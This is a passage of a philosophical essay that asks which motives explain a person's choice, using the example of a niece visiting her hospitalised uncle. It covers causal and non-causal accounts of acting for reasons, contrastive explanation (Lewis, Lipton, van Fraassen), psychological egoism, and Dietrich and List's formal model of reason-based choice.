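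This is a good argument that reasons have some influence on behaviour, but it doesn't settle which motive Ana acted on, since all three of hers make a visit more likely. Capraru therefore adds that if people's actual reasons always cause their actions, any non-causal mark of those reasons would have to occur exactly where causation does, which would be another coincidence. His opponents can reply that this is no coincidence if adopting an aim is what allows the corresponding motive to move someone. We could then tell which motive Ana acted on by finding which one caused her visit, but her aim would make it the motive she acted on.

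Capraru also discusses Julia Tanney and Giuseppina D'Oro, who hold that we explain an act by the reason that makes the most sense of it. He objects that this view portrays people as too rational, because it leaves little room for someone who has a good reason to act but acts on a worse one. The view may also make Ana's motive depend on who is explaining it. A cynical neighbour and an old friend might each think a different motive makes the most sense of her visit, but they can't both be right that it was the only one she acted on.

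### Does motivational strength settle it?

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength*, a 2004 doctoral dissertation, challenges the causal argument, which it says depends on cases where someone acts on one reason rather than another. If the reason acted on was the cause, we still need to know why it caused the act and the other reason did not. The dissertation's answer is that the reason acted on had greater motivational strength. But people who deny that reasons are causes can also say that some reasons are stronger than others. If strength explains the difference, these cases no longer favour the causal view.

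The dissertation argues that the usual theories of a motive's strength, including causal ones, are unsatisfactory. It argues instead for a form of interpretationism, roughly the view that facts about people's minds depend on the best overall interpretation of what they do. On this view, one of Ana's motives could be stronger than another without being a more powerful cause.

Causalists can reply that this treats two questions as one: what it is for Ana to act on her concern for her uncle, and why she acted on that concern rather than on her interest in the money. If two matches fall on dry straw and only one starts a fire, we can know which one lit the straw without knowing why the other went out. Davidson's claim is about what it is to act on a reason, and it could be true even if we never find out why the other reason had no effect.

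It is also doubtful that differences in strength explain why one motive is operative and another isn't. Strength helps explain a choice when motives favour different acts, as when Ana chooses between the hospital and a free afternoon. But her concern for her uncle, her promise and her interest in the money all favour going to the hospital. If their strengths are 5, 4 and 3, her concern for her uncle is the strongest, but it doesn't follow that the others had no effect. The strongest motive also need not be operative, as the case of the author embarrassed by his wish for immortality showed. The dissertation is right that causalists need to explain why only some motives are operative, but ranking them by strength doesn't do this.

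### Multiple incentives and the will

Vogelmann (2021), in *Willing and Wanting*, thinks that such cases, which he calls multiple-incentives cases, establish the more radical claim that desires do not move us at all. For example, Mary spends a few free hours volunteering at a soup kitchen to relieve the suffering of people in need. She also wants a university place and knows that volunteering would help her get one, but that is not why she volunteers.

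Vogelmann argues against the view that motives are forces. On this view, desires combine with beliefs to push us towards acts, desires that favour the same act add their pushes together, and we do whatever we are most strongly pushed to do. He adds the principle that if a desire is part of what moved someone to act, the act aims at satisfying that desire. Mary wants the university place and sees that volunteering would help, so if motives are forces, this desire must be part of what moves her. By Vogelmann's principle, her volunteering must then aim partly at getting into university, but it does not. He concludes that Mary herself, rather than her desires and beliefs, determines what she is aiming at, by exercising a capacity he calls the will.

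His argument depends on there being cases like Mary's, and he gives several reasons to think there are. People say "I didn't do it for the money", and we think this is sometimes true. A benevolent person doesn't become less benevolent by noticing that a kind act will also benefit her. And someone with a rich partner may know the relationship gives them financial security, yet stay only out of love. The rich partner may reasonably want money to play no part in that choice, without wanting the other to forget about the money or stop valuing security.

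These examples show that we take the distinction seriously, but not that people act on one incentive as often as they think. Experiments on how well people know their own motives bear on how often they do. It is more plausible that the rich person's partner sometimes gets what they hope for, though sceptics such as Latham will say that this is impossible. One genuine case is enough for the argument, and we would need a strong reason to think that there are none.

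The principle about goals is false as it stands. When Ana goes to the hospital because she is ashamed of thinking of the money, her desire for the money is part of what moves her, but she does not go in order to get it. We could restrict the principle to desires that move someone in the right way. Vogelmann's argument would still work, because on the view he attacks, Mary's desire for a university place pushes her towards volunteering as directly as her concern for the hungry does.

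It also wouldn't help to say that Mary aims only at the goal that would have been enough by itself to make her volunteer because, as Vogelmann objects, her aim would then depend on how keen she was on volleyball. The tests of what Ana would have done had a similar problem, since their results depended on the value of her free afternoon.

The weakest premise is that every motive a person recognises must help to cause the action. Nothing in Davidson's theory requires this, and it fits poorly with his claim that someone can have a reason and not act on it. A causalist can say that Mary's desire for a university place did not help to cause what she did. Vogelmann replies that this doesn't explain why the desire had no effect, since it was a live desire, it favoured what she did, and she had seen the connection.

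Sinhababu's explanation is that another desire can hold a motive back. Mary might not want her application to be her reason for helping people. Vogelmann answers with the example of an addict who wants more than anything not to act on a craving, and acts on it anyway. If so strong a desire can't hold back a craving, he doubts that Mary's can hold back her ambition. But addictive cravings are unusually hard to resist. Most people can keep a passing thought of money from influencing them more easily than a heroin addict can ignore a craving. The example shows that a desire not to act on a motive sometimes fails, which Sinhababu accepts.

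A more interesting objection arises when the decision becomes harder. Suppose Ana's concern for her uncle and her promise are both operative and have a combined force of 9. Her interest in the money would add 3, but it is idle. A friend then offers her a concert ticket, which has a force of 10. If the money stays idle, she goes to the concert, although her incentives to visit the hospital total 12. If she now takes the money into account, she becomes more motivated to visit without having learned anything new about visiting. Vogelmann argues that in either case her earlier motivation did not match how desirable she judged the visit to be. He finds it implausible that people can act from pure motives only when their motivation is out of line with their judgement.

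The causalist should accept most of this description and deny that it is a problem. If Ana thinks she ought not to visit a sick man for his money, she misjudges nothing by disregarding the money. She may be less motivated as a result, which is one drawback of acting from better motives. In other cases, a person has a motive that moves him only when it is needed. Someone may walk to work because he likes walking, though he knows it also saves the bus fare. One wet morning he nearly takes the bus, remembers the fare and walks. He has learned nothing new, but the fare moved him that morning and had not moved him the day before. This seems ordinary, and it doesn't show that anything was wrong with his motivation on dry days.

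### What the will would add

Even if Mary's desires and beliefs did not determine what she was aiming at, her attention or habits might do so, rather than an irreducible will. Vogelmann needs to show that the will explains the difference better than attention or habits do.

On his account, the will is a capacity for practical reasoning that ends in an intention, which is a plan with a goal and a strategy for achieving it. Mary could plan to volunteer in order to help the hungry, or in order to both help them and get into university. Her strategy would be the same, but she would check her progress differently. If she had both goals and the university announced that it did not consider volunteering, part of her plan would have failed and she would have to reconsider. If her plan was only to help the hungry, the announcement might disappoint her but would not affect what she was doing at the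 soup kitchen.

This improves on saying only that her act had one aim and not another, but causalists can use it too. Many of them already believe in intentions, and can say that the operative motive is the one that caused the agent to adopt the goal in her plan.

Vogelmann denies that this would be enough, because he thinks the agent contributes something that we cannot reduce to the effects of her mental states. Gilbert Ryle objected that if acts are voluntary because they come from acts of will, we have to ask whether the acts of will are voluntary, and so on without end. Vogelmann replies that he is not using the will to explain what makes acts voluntary. Exercising the will is something the agent does, but it need not be an intentional action done for a reason.

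That answers Ryle, but a similar difficulty remains. Suppose Mary settles on helping the hungry as her only goal. If she does so because she dislikes the idea of using the hungry to get into university, then that dislike determines which of her other motives she acts on, as Sinhababu would predict. If she does so for no reason, we can't explain why she left out her ambition to get into university. Causalists who said that her ambition was idle faced the same complaint.

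### Ana with the money in mind

The accounts differ in how they describe Ana if she thinks about the inheritance on the bus and knows that the visit will help to secure it, but the money is not why she goes.

| Account | Why the money is not what she went for | When she would have gone partly for the money |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Her desire for it did not cause the visit, or did so only by a deviant route | It helped to cause the visit in the right way |
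| Purposive | The visit did not aim at securing it | Securing it was one of the visit's aims |
| Accompanying intention | She did not intend to secure it by going | She intended to secure it by going |
| Strength, without adding | It was a weaker motive than the one she acted on | No clear answer, since the account picks out one motive |
| Strength, with all motives added | The account cannot allow this | She wanted it and saw that a visit would help |
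| Will | She settled on a plan that left it out | Her plan included it |

If she is ashamed of thinking about the money, most of these accounts differ little, since her shame explains why the money had no influence. They disagree if she is relaxed about it, thinks "that will do me no harm either" and goes back to looking out of the window. Adding up all her motives implies that she is now going partly for the money. A causalist can wait to see whether the thought directs anything she does, and defenders of aims and plans would look for much the same evidence. If her uncle sleeps through the whole afternoon and nobody tells him that she came, a niece who had gone partly for the money would still have to do something about that to achieve her aim.

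## Why an explanation of a choice need not name every motive

Suppose Ana visited her uncle in the hospital partly to comfort him and partly because she had promised to, and not for the money. On Monday a colleague asks why she spent Saturday at the hospital, and she says she had promised her uncle a visit. Her answer is true and satisfies the colleague, although it leaves out a good deal.

| What Ana leaves out | Example | What the colleague would learn from it |
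|---|---|---|
| A motive she had but did not act on | her hope of inheriting | something else she wants, but nothing else she went for |
| Another intrinsic motive she acted on | her concern for her uncle's comfort | something else she went for |
| Links between an intrinsic motive and the act | wanting to make the visit, and so wanting to catch the bus | how valuing her word got her to the ward |
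| Conditions that are not motives | her habit of checking her diary, her ability to walk to the stop, her belief that the ward is open | what else had to be in place |

An exhaustive explanation would name every motive Ana had, or at least every operative one. Her answer does neither.

Sometimes a condition that is not a motive fully answers the question of why someone did something. In *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, Bas van Fraassen imagines being asked why he got up at seven. He can say that the milkman's clatter woke him if the questioner wants to know what led up to it, but if the questioner wants his motive, he has to say that he had none in particular and got up out of habit.

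### Explaining as giving information

The philosopher David Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash may include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and the bad upbringing that made him reckless. If one person blames the tyre and another the drink, Lewis thinks they need not disagree about what caused the crash. They are picking out different parts of its history because they are interested in different things.

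Similarly, the neighbour who explained Ana's visit by her promise and the one who explained it by her uncle's comfort are both right. The neighbour who said she went for the money is wrong, because that motive did not contribute to her going.

Nobody could give the whole causal history of a visit. It includes the building of the hospital and the birth of Ana's grandmother, and between any two events in it there are usually others. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel still thought there was an ideal explanation, an argument from laws and particular facts that together imply the event. He compared a statement that mentions only one cause to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replies that the treasure is more like coins scattered over the sea bed by a shipwreck, each worth having, though nobody will ever find them all.

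A motive can be operative without being sufficient, as Ana's promise is when her free afternoon has a force of 8. Hempel's standard is appealing because we would like an explanation to include enough to produce the act. Adding Ana's concern for her uncle would give us motives strong enough to outweigh the afternoon, but would still leave out how she came to promise and how she got there. An adequate answer to a question about a choice may include more or less than what is enough to produce the choice.

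This holds whether or not we take motives to be causes. Someone who thinks we explain acts by their aims can also say that Ana had two aims and mentioned only one.

We can also explain a choice by saying what did not lead to it. In Lewis's example, a CIA man was present when a foreign dignitary dropped dead, and the explanation "just coincidence" rules out a plot. "Because I wanted to" can be used in the same way. In *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, Andrew says he returned some stolen property because he wanted to. He may mean that nobody forced him, or that he was not just trying to stay out of jail. Either way, he has excluded some explanations without giving his own reason.

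### Visiting rather than phoning

Which of Ana's motives belong in the answer depends on what the questioner is comparing the visit with. Suppose she could have phoned her uncle in the evening instead, and she thinks a long call would have comforted him just as much. Suppose also that her free afternoon has a force of only 4 this week. The table shows the forces for each option, compared with doing nothing.

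| Option | Comfort | Promise | Free afternoon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | 5 | 6 | −4 | 7 |
| Phone | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If someone asks why Ana visited her uncle rather than doing nothing, she can mention his comfort, her promise or both. If they ask why she visited rather than phoned, only the promise explains her choice, because his comfort favours visiting and phoning equally. Without the promise, her motives would have favoured phoning by 5 to 1. She still went partly for his comfort.

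If Ana thought less of phone calls, so that her uncle's comfort favoured calling with a force of only 2, his comfort would become part of why she visited rather than phoned.

On van Fraassen's theory, a why-question has a topic, a set of alternatives to it, and a kind of factor that counts as relevant. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate it rather than giving it back to Eve, or why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit. "He was hungry" answers only the first. The relevant kind of factor can also vary. A father who asks why the porch light is on usually wants to hear that the family is expecting company, but if he and his son are rewiring the house, he may want to hear about the switch.

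### What makes the difference

Lewis and Peter Lipton disagree about what a contrastive explanation has to provide. Lewis holds that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we have to cite something in the history of what happened that would not have been in the history of the alternative. For example, he visited Melbourne in 1979 because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped to cause the trip, but it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford, since it would equally have helped to cause a trip to Oxford.

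Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, objects that this condition is too easy to meet. If Oxford had also invited Lewis, the invitation from Monash would not explain why he went to Monash instead. Yet it would still meet Lewis's condition, because an invitation from Monash would not have caused a trip to Oxford. Or suppose Ana had also promised to help a friend move house that Saturday. Her promise to her uncle helped cause the visit and would not have caused her to help the friend. But it can't by itself explain why she chose her uncle, because she had promised them both.

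Lipton instead looks for a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case of the alternative. The invitation from Monash explains the choice if Oxford sent none, and Ana's promise to visit explains why she visited rather than phoned, because she had not promised to phone. His account also covers comparisons between things that could both have happened. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than last year, and a lack of food reserves may explain why the famine is in India rather than in another country with the same drought. If Ana's sister is just as fond of their uncle but promised nothing, the promise may explain why Ana was at the hospital and her sister was not.

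Lipton admits that he has not said exactly what makes something a counterpart, or what to do when several differences favour opposite outcomes. For motives, the strength rule helps with the second problem. Ana's promise favours visiting over phoning by 6, and the free afternoon favours phoning by 4, so the promise explains her choice and the afternoon explains why it was closer than it would otherwise have been. This assumes that Ana weighed her motives, which she may not have done if she simply keeps her promises.

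Lipton's account is better for Ana's case, and it also shows why a longer explanation can be less useful. He imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a complete list of conditions that together guarantee the smoke. Many of these conditions also make the car run, so removing one could wreck the engine. He would do better to ask why the car is smoking rather than running normally, because this contrastive question lets him take for granted everything a smoking car and a normal one share.

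Motives sometimes cannot explain why someone chose one option over another. According to *Beyond Rationalism*, Joseph Raz thinks that an agent's reasons often do not favour what she does over every alternative, so something else must explain why she does it rather than one of the others. For example, Ana wanted to bring her uncle fruit, and he likes both pears and grapes. She bought pears because they were nearer the till, so even a complete list of her motives would not explain why she chose them over grapes.

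### Guessing the contrast

People seldom say which contrast they have in mind. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he said that was where the money was. His answer explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner presumably wanted to know why he robbed anything.

Besch and Gerstenberg, in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, studied how people work out which contrast a questioner has in mind. They gave 200 people in the United States 15 short stories, three versions of each of five scenarios. In one scenario, Sally opens a window and somebody asks why. One group chose whether the questioner meant why Sally opened it rather than Frank, why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, or why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Three other groups judged the same alternatives in different ways.

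The contrast people chose correlated most strongly with what others thought could have happened instead (0.82). The correlation was weaker for what seemed closest to the actual event (0.62) and for what people who had not yet heard the outcome thought could happen next (0.58). The participants had only three contrasts to choose from, so the study doesn't show which ones they would have thought of themselves. But the result fits how we would interpret a question about Ana. If she usually phones her uncle, a friend who asks why she visited probably wants to know why she didn't phone, and "to cheer him up" wouldn't answer that.

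### Desires in the background

In "Backgrounding Desire" (1990), Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that Ana's desires can explain her decision even if she does not think about them. A desire is in the *background* of a decision if it is among the desires and beliefs that produce the decision and make sense of it. A desire is in the *foreground* if the agent believes she has it, is moved by the thought that an option would satisfy it, and treats this as a justification for choosing that option.

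Pettit and Smith hold that a desire is always in the background of a choice but need not be in the foreground. So if Ana explains her choice by saying "He was lonely", and a friend explains it by saying "She wanted him to have company", their explanations don't compete, because Ana has given her motivating reason and her friend has given her motive.

A desire can be in the foreground, but then the motive is usually odd. In an example from *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions*, someone at a lecture feels a persistent urge to remove a thread from a stranger's jacket. He decides against it, but the urge is so distracting that he finally pulls the thread off so that he can concentrate. He is now acting on a thought about his own desire, and anything else that got rid of the urge would have worked as well. Ana's concern for her uncle is different, because a pill that stopped her caring about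 him would leave him as lonely as before.

The distinction answers a bad argument against the view that there is always a desire in the background of an action. The argument is that a desire can't have moved Ana because it never entered her deliberation. The distinction doesn't prove the view, though, and someone who denies that every action needs a desire will still reject it.

### Desires that people leave out or deny

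What people say about their desires is also an incomplete guide to what they want. *How Verbal Reports of Desire May Mislead* describes two reasons for this, one of which is that "I don't want to" is ambiguous. If Ana says she doesn't want her office repainted, she may mean only that she has no desire for it. If she says she doesn't want to go to the dentist, she probably means that she wants not to go, though she may also want to go for the sake of her teeth. When people say they *really* don't want to go, they are reporting a strong desire not to go, since the absence of a desire can't be strong.

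The other reason is that people try to say only what is informative, as the philosopher Paul Grice observed. Most of our many desires are weak or obvious. A person might, for example, slightly want their desk to be on fire because it would be warm. Listeners therefore assume that a desire someone mentions is strong or notable, and speakers leave out desires that are neither, or may even deny having them. Someone who says he doesn't want to go to work may mean that he doesn't enjoy it, and would admit if pressed that he wants to go so that he can pay the rent.

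The paper uses these points to defend the view that people act only on desires. Critics of that view cite people who say "I didn't want to, but duty called". The paper replies that these people may be reporting a desire not to act, which is consistent with also wanting to act out of a sense of duty. This removes the apparent counterexample but does not show that they have the second desire, which the theory of motivation or some other evidence would have to establish.

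The same caution applies to Ana's silence about the will. She may not mention it because it had nothing to do with her visit, because everyone in the family already knows about it, or because she is embarrassed. If she says "I didn't go for the money", she is not denying that she wants it.

### When a partial explanation is false or misleading

An explanation that omits a motive becomes false if the speaker adds that there was no other. "She went because she had promised" is true of Ana, but "She went only because she had promised" is false, since she also went to comfort her uncle. An explanation is also false if it cites a motive she had but did not act on, even if that motive would make sense of her visit.

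A true explanation can mislead. Suppose her uncle wonders whether she will come again, so he asks why she came. If she says "I promised", he may conclude that he won't see her for months now that she has kept her promise. The same answer didn't mislead her colleague, who only wanted to know what had taken up her Saturday.

Lewis lists several ways an explanation can be unsatisfactory. The information may be false, meagre, already familiar, or about the wrong part of the history. The speaker may have had no good grounds for it, even if it is true. The speaker may also bury what matters in jumbled detail, or leave a listener's existing mistake uncorrected. Van Fraassen adds that an answer can lose its value when we compare it with a better one. The colleague learns little from "She wanted to see her uncle" once he knows about the promise.

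For explanations of choices, these points suggest five conditions. A partial explanation is a good one if:

1. the agent acted on each motive it cites;
2. at least one of those motives favoured what she did over the alternative the questioner has in mind;
3. the speaker does not state or imply that she acted on no other motive, unless that is true;
4. nothing left out would change the answer to what the questioner is trying to find out; and
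5. the speaker has good grounds for it.

The first condition is about truth, and the others are partly about the audience. Ana's uncle and her colleague need to hear different things, but the motives she acted on are the same whoever is asking.

### Could anyone refute such an explanation?

If explanations may leave motives out, it can seem impossible to prove one wrong. Someone might say that Ana went because she had promised. If we then discover that she was also worried about her uncle, that person can reply that they never denied it.

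The reply is fair, because finding another motive does not refute the original claim. To refute it, we would have to show that Ana did not act on her promise, for example because she had forgotten it by Saturday. If she learned on Friday that she had promised to come on Sunday, and did not change her plans for either day, that would count against the explanation, but not decisively. Her concern for her uncle might have been enough to take her there on Saturday, and something else might have kept her away on Sunday.

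A defender could respond to each discovery by adding another motive. If Ana goes on Saturday after learning that she promised Sunday, the defender might say that she went to comfort her uncle. But that is a new explanation, and the defender has to give up the claim that she went on Saturday to keep her promise. We can test the new explanation too, for instance by asking whether she would still have gone if a friend of his had been sitting with him all day.

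The claim that Ana had some motive or other is almost impossible to refute. Lewis discusses the doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. This explanation excludes very little, though it does rule out the possibility that opium is inert and the dealers secretly slip their customers a real sedative. "She had some motive" is a poor explanation for the same reason, whereas "She went because she had promised" excludes every case in which the promise did not motivate her.

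### Was there something in it for her?

Psychological egoists claim that each person has "but one ultimate aim: her own welfare", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. According to Joel Feinberg's *Psychological Egoism*, they regard this as a consequence of psychological laws, not a coincidence. The opposing view, psychological altruism, makes a much weaker claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* defines it as the view that some of our ultimate desires, here called intrinsic motives, are altruistic.

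It is easy to find something self-regarding in almost any kind act. Hugh LaFollette's *The Truth in Psychological Egoism* points out that moral people take satisfaction in being moral, and that loving parents enjoy caring for their children and being needed. Ana stands to inherit, and she would also feel guilty if she stayed at home. An egoist who wants to conclude from this that her visit was selfish has to establish four things:

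1. Ana had a self-regarding motive for the visit.
2. She acted on it.
3. She acted on no other intrinsic motive.
4. The same is true of everyone, whenever they act.

Ana can want the inheritance without that being why she goes. If she goes partly for the money, she may also be going for her uncle's sake. And even if she went only for the money, her sister might have gone out of kindness.

Egoists sometimes argue from the first step to the third on the grounds that people always get satisfaction from doing what they wanted to do. Hauptli's *Supplement on Feinberg's "Psychological Egoism"* reports a comparison from William James that shows the mistake. An ocean liner burns coal throughout its voyage, but it does not cross the Atlantic in order to burn coal. Similarly, Ana may be pleased all afternoon that she came, even if she did not come for the pleasure.

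Feinberg also discusses a story about Abraham Lincoln, who was arguing in a coach that all good deeds are selfish when he saw some piglets about to drown. He stopped the coach and rescued them. Asked where the selfishness was, he said he would otherwise have had no peace of mind all day. Feinberg answers that Lincoln could only have felt satisfied at saving the pigs if he had already wanted something other than his own satisfaction. This is plausible, but an egoist could say that Lincoln only wanted to stop being distressed by the noise. If that were so, though, telling the coachman to drive faster would also have given him what he wanted.

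The egoist's best reply is to accept that Ana acted on her concern for her uncle but say that this concern was merely instrumental, because she wanted him to be comfortable only so that she would not feel guilty. The logic of explanation does not rule out this motivational structure. But the fact that she would feel guilty does not establish that this is why she wants him to be comfortable, since she might feel guilty precisely because she cares about him.

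Egoists therefore need an explanation of Ana's visit that accounts for every intrinsic motive she acted on, but their opponents do not. If she went even partly because she wanted her uncle to be comfortable for his own sake, egoism is false, whatever her other motives were. Psychologists who study altruism have tried to find out by experiment whether people ever act on a motive like that.

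## Formal models of the motives behind a choice

Economists usually explain a choice by a preference ranking. If Ana ranks visiting her uncle above phoning him, and phoning him above doing neither, standard choice theory predicts that she will visit if she can and phone if the ward is closed. A utility function puts numbers on the ranking so that the theory can also cover uncertain outcomes. But neither the ranking nor the utility function shows why Ana wants to visit. The three neighbours each gave a different motive for the visit, yet they could all accept the same ranking.

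Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, make this complaint using a choice of career. If someone asks why you chose teaching over banking, they learn very little if you answer "I preferred it". It would help more to say that you saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and banking as a way to make money, and that you cared more about contributing.

A ranking also doesn't help much with new options. If the hospital starts offering video calls, Ana's ranking of the other three options doesn't show where a video call belongs. If we knew that she cared about her uncle's comfort and her promise, we could infer that she would probably treat it much like a phone call.

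### Ranking options by their properties

In the basic version of their model, which Dietrich and List (2013) present in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, an agent's preferences depend on the properties of the options. Each property is true of some options and false of others. In a given situation, only some properties are *motivationally salient*, which means roughly that the agent uses them in forming preferences. Call the set of salient properties M. The agent also has a *weighing relation*, written ≥, which ranks combinations of properties. The agent likes option x at least as much as option y in state M exactly when the salient properties of x rank at least as high as those of y:

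x ≿ y in state M if and only if {P in M : P is true of x} ≥ {P in M : P is true of y}

M can change from one situation to the next, but the weighing relation stays the same. A person's preferences can therefore change when they start or stop caring about some property, even if they learn nothing new about the options.

Suppose the only properties that might matter to Ana are her uncle's comfort, keeping her word, and gain, meaning that the option protects her inheritance. We leave out her free afternoon for now. She thinks a long phone call would comfort her uncle as much as a visit, but would not keep her promise or stop him from being upset that she hadn't come.

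| Option | Comfort | Word kept | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit | yes | yes | yes |
| Phone | yes | no | no |
| Stay at home | no | no | no |

Suppose also that her weighing relation ranks combinations by adding weights of 5 for comfort, 4 for keeping her word and 3 for gain. The eight possible sets of salient properties produce only four rankings.

| Salient properties | Ana's ranking |
|---|---|
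| None | all three tie |
| Comfort | visit and phone tie, then home |
| Word kept, gain, or both | visit, then phone and home tie |
| Comfort with word kept, gain, or both | visit, then phone, then home |

Visiting is her single favourite option in six of the eight cases.

### The axioms and the theorem

The model would be of little interest if we could fit it to any preferences at all. In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2013) show that it is equivalent to two conditions on how preferences change with the salient properties:

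1. If two options have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If more properties become salient, but none of them is true of either of two options, the agent's preference between those two options stays the same.

The first axiom implies that Ana is indifferent between visiting and phoning if she cares only about comfort. The second implies that her preference between phoning and staying at home can't change if she also comes to care about her promise, since neither option would keep it.

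The theorem assumes that in each state the agent can rank all the options consistently, and that if M₁ and M₂ are possible sets of salient properties, then so is the set of properties they share. Under these assumptions, an agent satisfies both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates the agent's preferences in every state.

Any preferences the model generates clearly satisfy the axioms. It is harder to show that the axioms are enough. Suppose that Ana compares x with y in state M, and x′ with y′ in state M′. In both comparisons, the salient properties of the first option form the set S, and those of the second form the set T. We need to show that she must rank the two pairs in the same way.

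Every property in S or T belongs to both M and M′, so it belongs to the state containing only the properties they share. Moving from that shared state to M adds only properties that neither x nor y has, so by the second axiom her preference between x and y stays the same. The same argument applies to x′ and y′ when moving from the shared state to M′. In the shared state, x and x′ have the same salient properties, as do y and y′, so by the first axiom she is indifferent within each pair. She must therefore rank x against y as she ranks x′ against y′, and we can record both preferences as one ranking of S against T.

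The assumption about shared properties allows some motives to crowd out others. Dietrich and List mention Richard Titmuss's suggestion that people who think about being paid for giving blood may overlook the good it does. Ana might similarly be unable to care about comfort and gain at the same time. But if she can care about comfort alone and about gain alone, the theorem requires that she could also care about neither.

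The second axiom has apparent counterexamples. In one, a man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. He then starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux and prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. Dietrich and List reply that he must also have started to care whether the food is sophisticated, a property that one of the restaurants has. That is plausible here, but if we could add a property whenever the axiom seemed to fail, no evidence would count against it. They accept that the model makes testable predictions only if we limit the properties in advance. If we allowed "being this very option in this very situation" as a property, we could fit the model to any choices.

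### What the weights add

The weights in Ana's example are a special case. They make the model much like the strength rule, except that we add up only the salient properties rather than everything she wants. This lets us record that Ana wants the inheritance but doesn't take it into account.

In a model without additive weights, a property can count in favour of an option in one combination and against it in another. Ana might prefer gain alone to neither gain nor comfort, but prefer comfort alone to comfort with gain, because she dislikes profiting from a kindness. The general model allows this ranking, but no fixed weight for gain could represent it.

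The weighing relation can even be circular. In another of Dietrich and List's examples, every car on the market has exactly two of the three properties fast, big and environmentally friendly. A buyer might rank fast above big, big above environmentally friendly, and environmentally friendly above fast, yet have consistent preferences in every state. This is possible because no car has only one of the properties, so the buyer never has to rank all three individually in the same state. If there were a car for every combination of the properties, the circle would be impossible.

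Ana's options have a similar gap. She can't keep her word without protecting her inheritance, or protect her inheritance without keeping her word. So even if we knew how she would rank visiting, phoning and staying at home in every state, we would not know whether she would put her promise before the money.

### Different motives, the same ranking

Suppose one version of Ana cares about comfort and her promise, and another cares about comfort and gain. Both rank visiting first, phoning second and staying at home last. They would make the same choice from any selection of these options, so we would need a choice among other options to tell them apart.

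Suppose Ana can visit her uncle only once, on Saturday or Sunday, and his solicitor is coming on Sunday to revise the will. A visit on either day would bring comfort. She would also keep her word by visiting on Saturday, but she believes that only a Sunday visit would protect her inheritance.

| Salient properties | Saturday | Sunday | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, word kept | 9 | 5 | Saturday |
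| Comfort, gain | 5 | 8 | Sunday |
| Comfort, word kept, gain | 9 | 8 | Saturday |

If Ana goes on Saturday, we can rule out that she cares only about comfort and gain. But she may still care about all three properties and put her promise before the money. To test this, we could suppose instead that the solicitor is coming at four on Saturday. A visit at two or at four would comfort her uncle and keep her word, but only the later one would protect her inheritance. If she doesn't care about the money, she should be indifferent between the two times, and a slightly longer wait for the bus home after the later visit would be enough to make her choose two o'clock.

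These inferences assume that the same properties are salient in the new choice as in the old one. Dietrich and List describe a dinner guest, William, who politely avoids taking the last fruit of its kind. Offered two small apples and one big banana, he takes an apple. If someone adds a chocolate-covered pear to the basket, the smell makes him forget his manners and he takes the banana. That does not mean he never cared about politeness. Similarly, if Ana chooses Sunday, she may be going for the money only because hearing about the solicitor made her think of it.

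Dietrich and List (2013), in *Reason-Based Rationalization*, propose a way to infer salient properties from choices. Someone who picks a large blue T-shirt over a small red one may have wanted the size or the colour, so they look for choices between options that differ as little as possible and count a property as salient if it makes a difference there. This method cannot separate properties that always go together. They imagine a voter who chooses between experienced candidates, who are all old, and inexperienced ones, who are all young. If he votes for experience, his choices don't show whether he likes experience or dislikes youth, and the method counts both properties as salient. Similarly, if we saw Ana choose only among her original three options, it would count both her promise and the money. This would reflect a lack of evidence and would not show that she acted on both.

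Different accounts can also fit all the choices we have seen but predict different future choices. To decide between such accounts, Dietrich and List suggest looking at what people say about their choices or how their brains respond to particular properties, and preferring simpler accounts.

### Schwarz's criticism

In the blog post *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz calls the theory "a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, with an added element of flexibility". In multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa developed for applied work, people value options for their combinations of attributes. The added flexibility is that the relevant attributes can change with the situation. Schwarz likes multi-attribute utility theory, so he does not object to most of the mathematics, but he doubts that Dietrich and List's theory identifies an agent's reasons.

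Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which the colour of the cup is the only salient property, and you rank red above blue, would predict your choice correctly, but the colour is not your reason. Dietrich and List could reply that we should swap the cups and see whether you still choose coffee. That would show which property makes a difference to your choices, but it would not explain what it is for taste to be your reason.

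Schwarz suggests that they could define a salient property as one that is a reason for the agent's preference. The coffee drinker's salient property would then be taste by definition. But we could no longer use salience to explain what makes something a reason, because we would have to know the agent's reasons to know which properties were salient. It would also be unclear what salience had to do with attention. Ana may think hard about the will on the bus even though the money is not why she is going. The money would then be salient in the sense that she notices it, but not in the sense that it shapes her preference.

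He also points out that the model leaves out many ordinary reasons. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but only because the umbrella will then help you stay warm and dry, which is what you like about carrying it. Schwarz therefore distinguishes reasons that are part of what we ultimately value from reasons to think that an option will promote it. Dietrich and List model only the first kind.

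Similarly, Ana's reason for catching the one o'clock bus is that no other bus arrives during visiting hours, but this fact would not appear among the properties salient to her. The model also does not explain why she cares about the properties that do appear, so we could know that comfort is salient to her without knowing her operative intrinsic motivation.

### Mental facts or summaries of behaviour

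Another dispute is about what we mean when we ascribe preferences or salient properties to Ana. In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) define behaviourism as the view that talk of mental states in economics merely redescribes what people do. Mentalists hold that mental states are real, as electrons are, even though we can't observe them directly.

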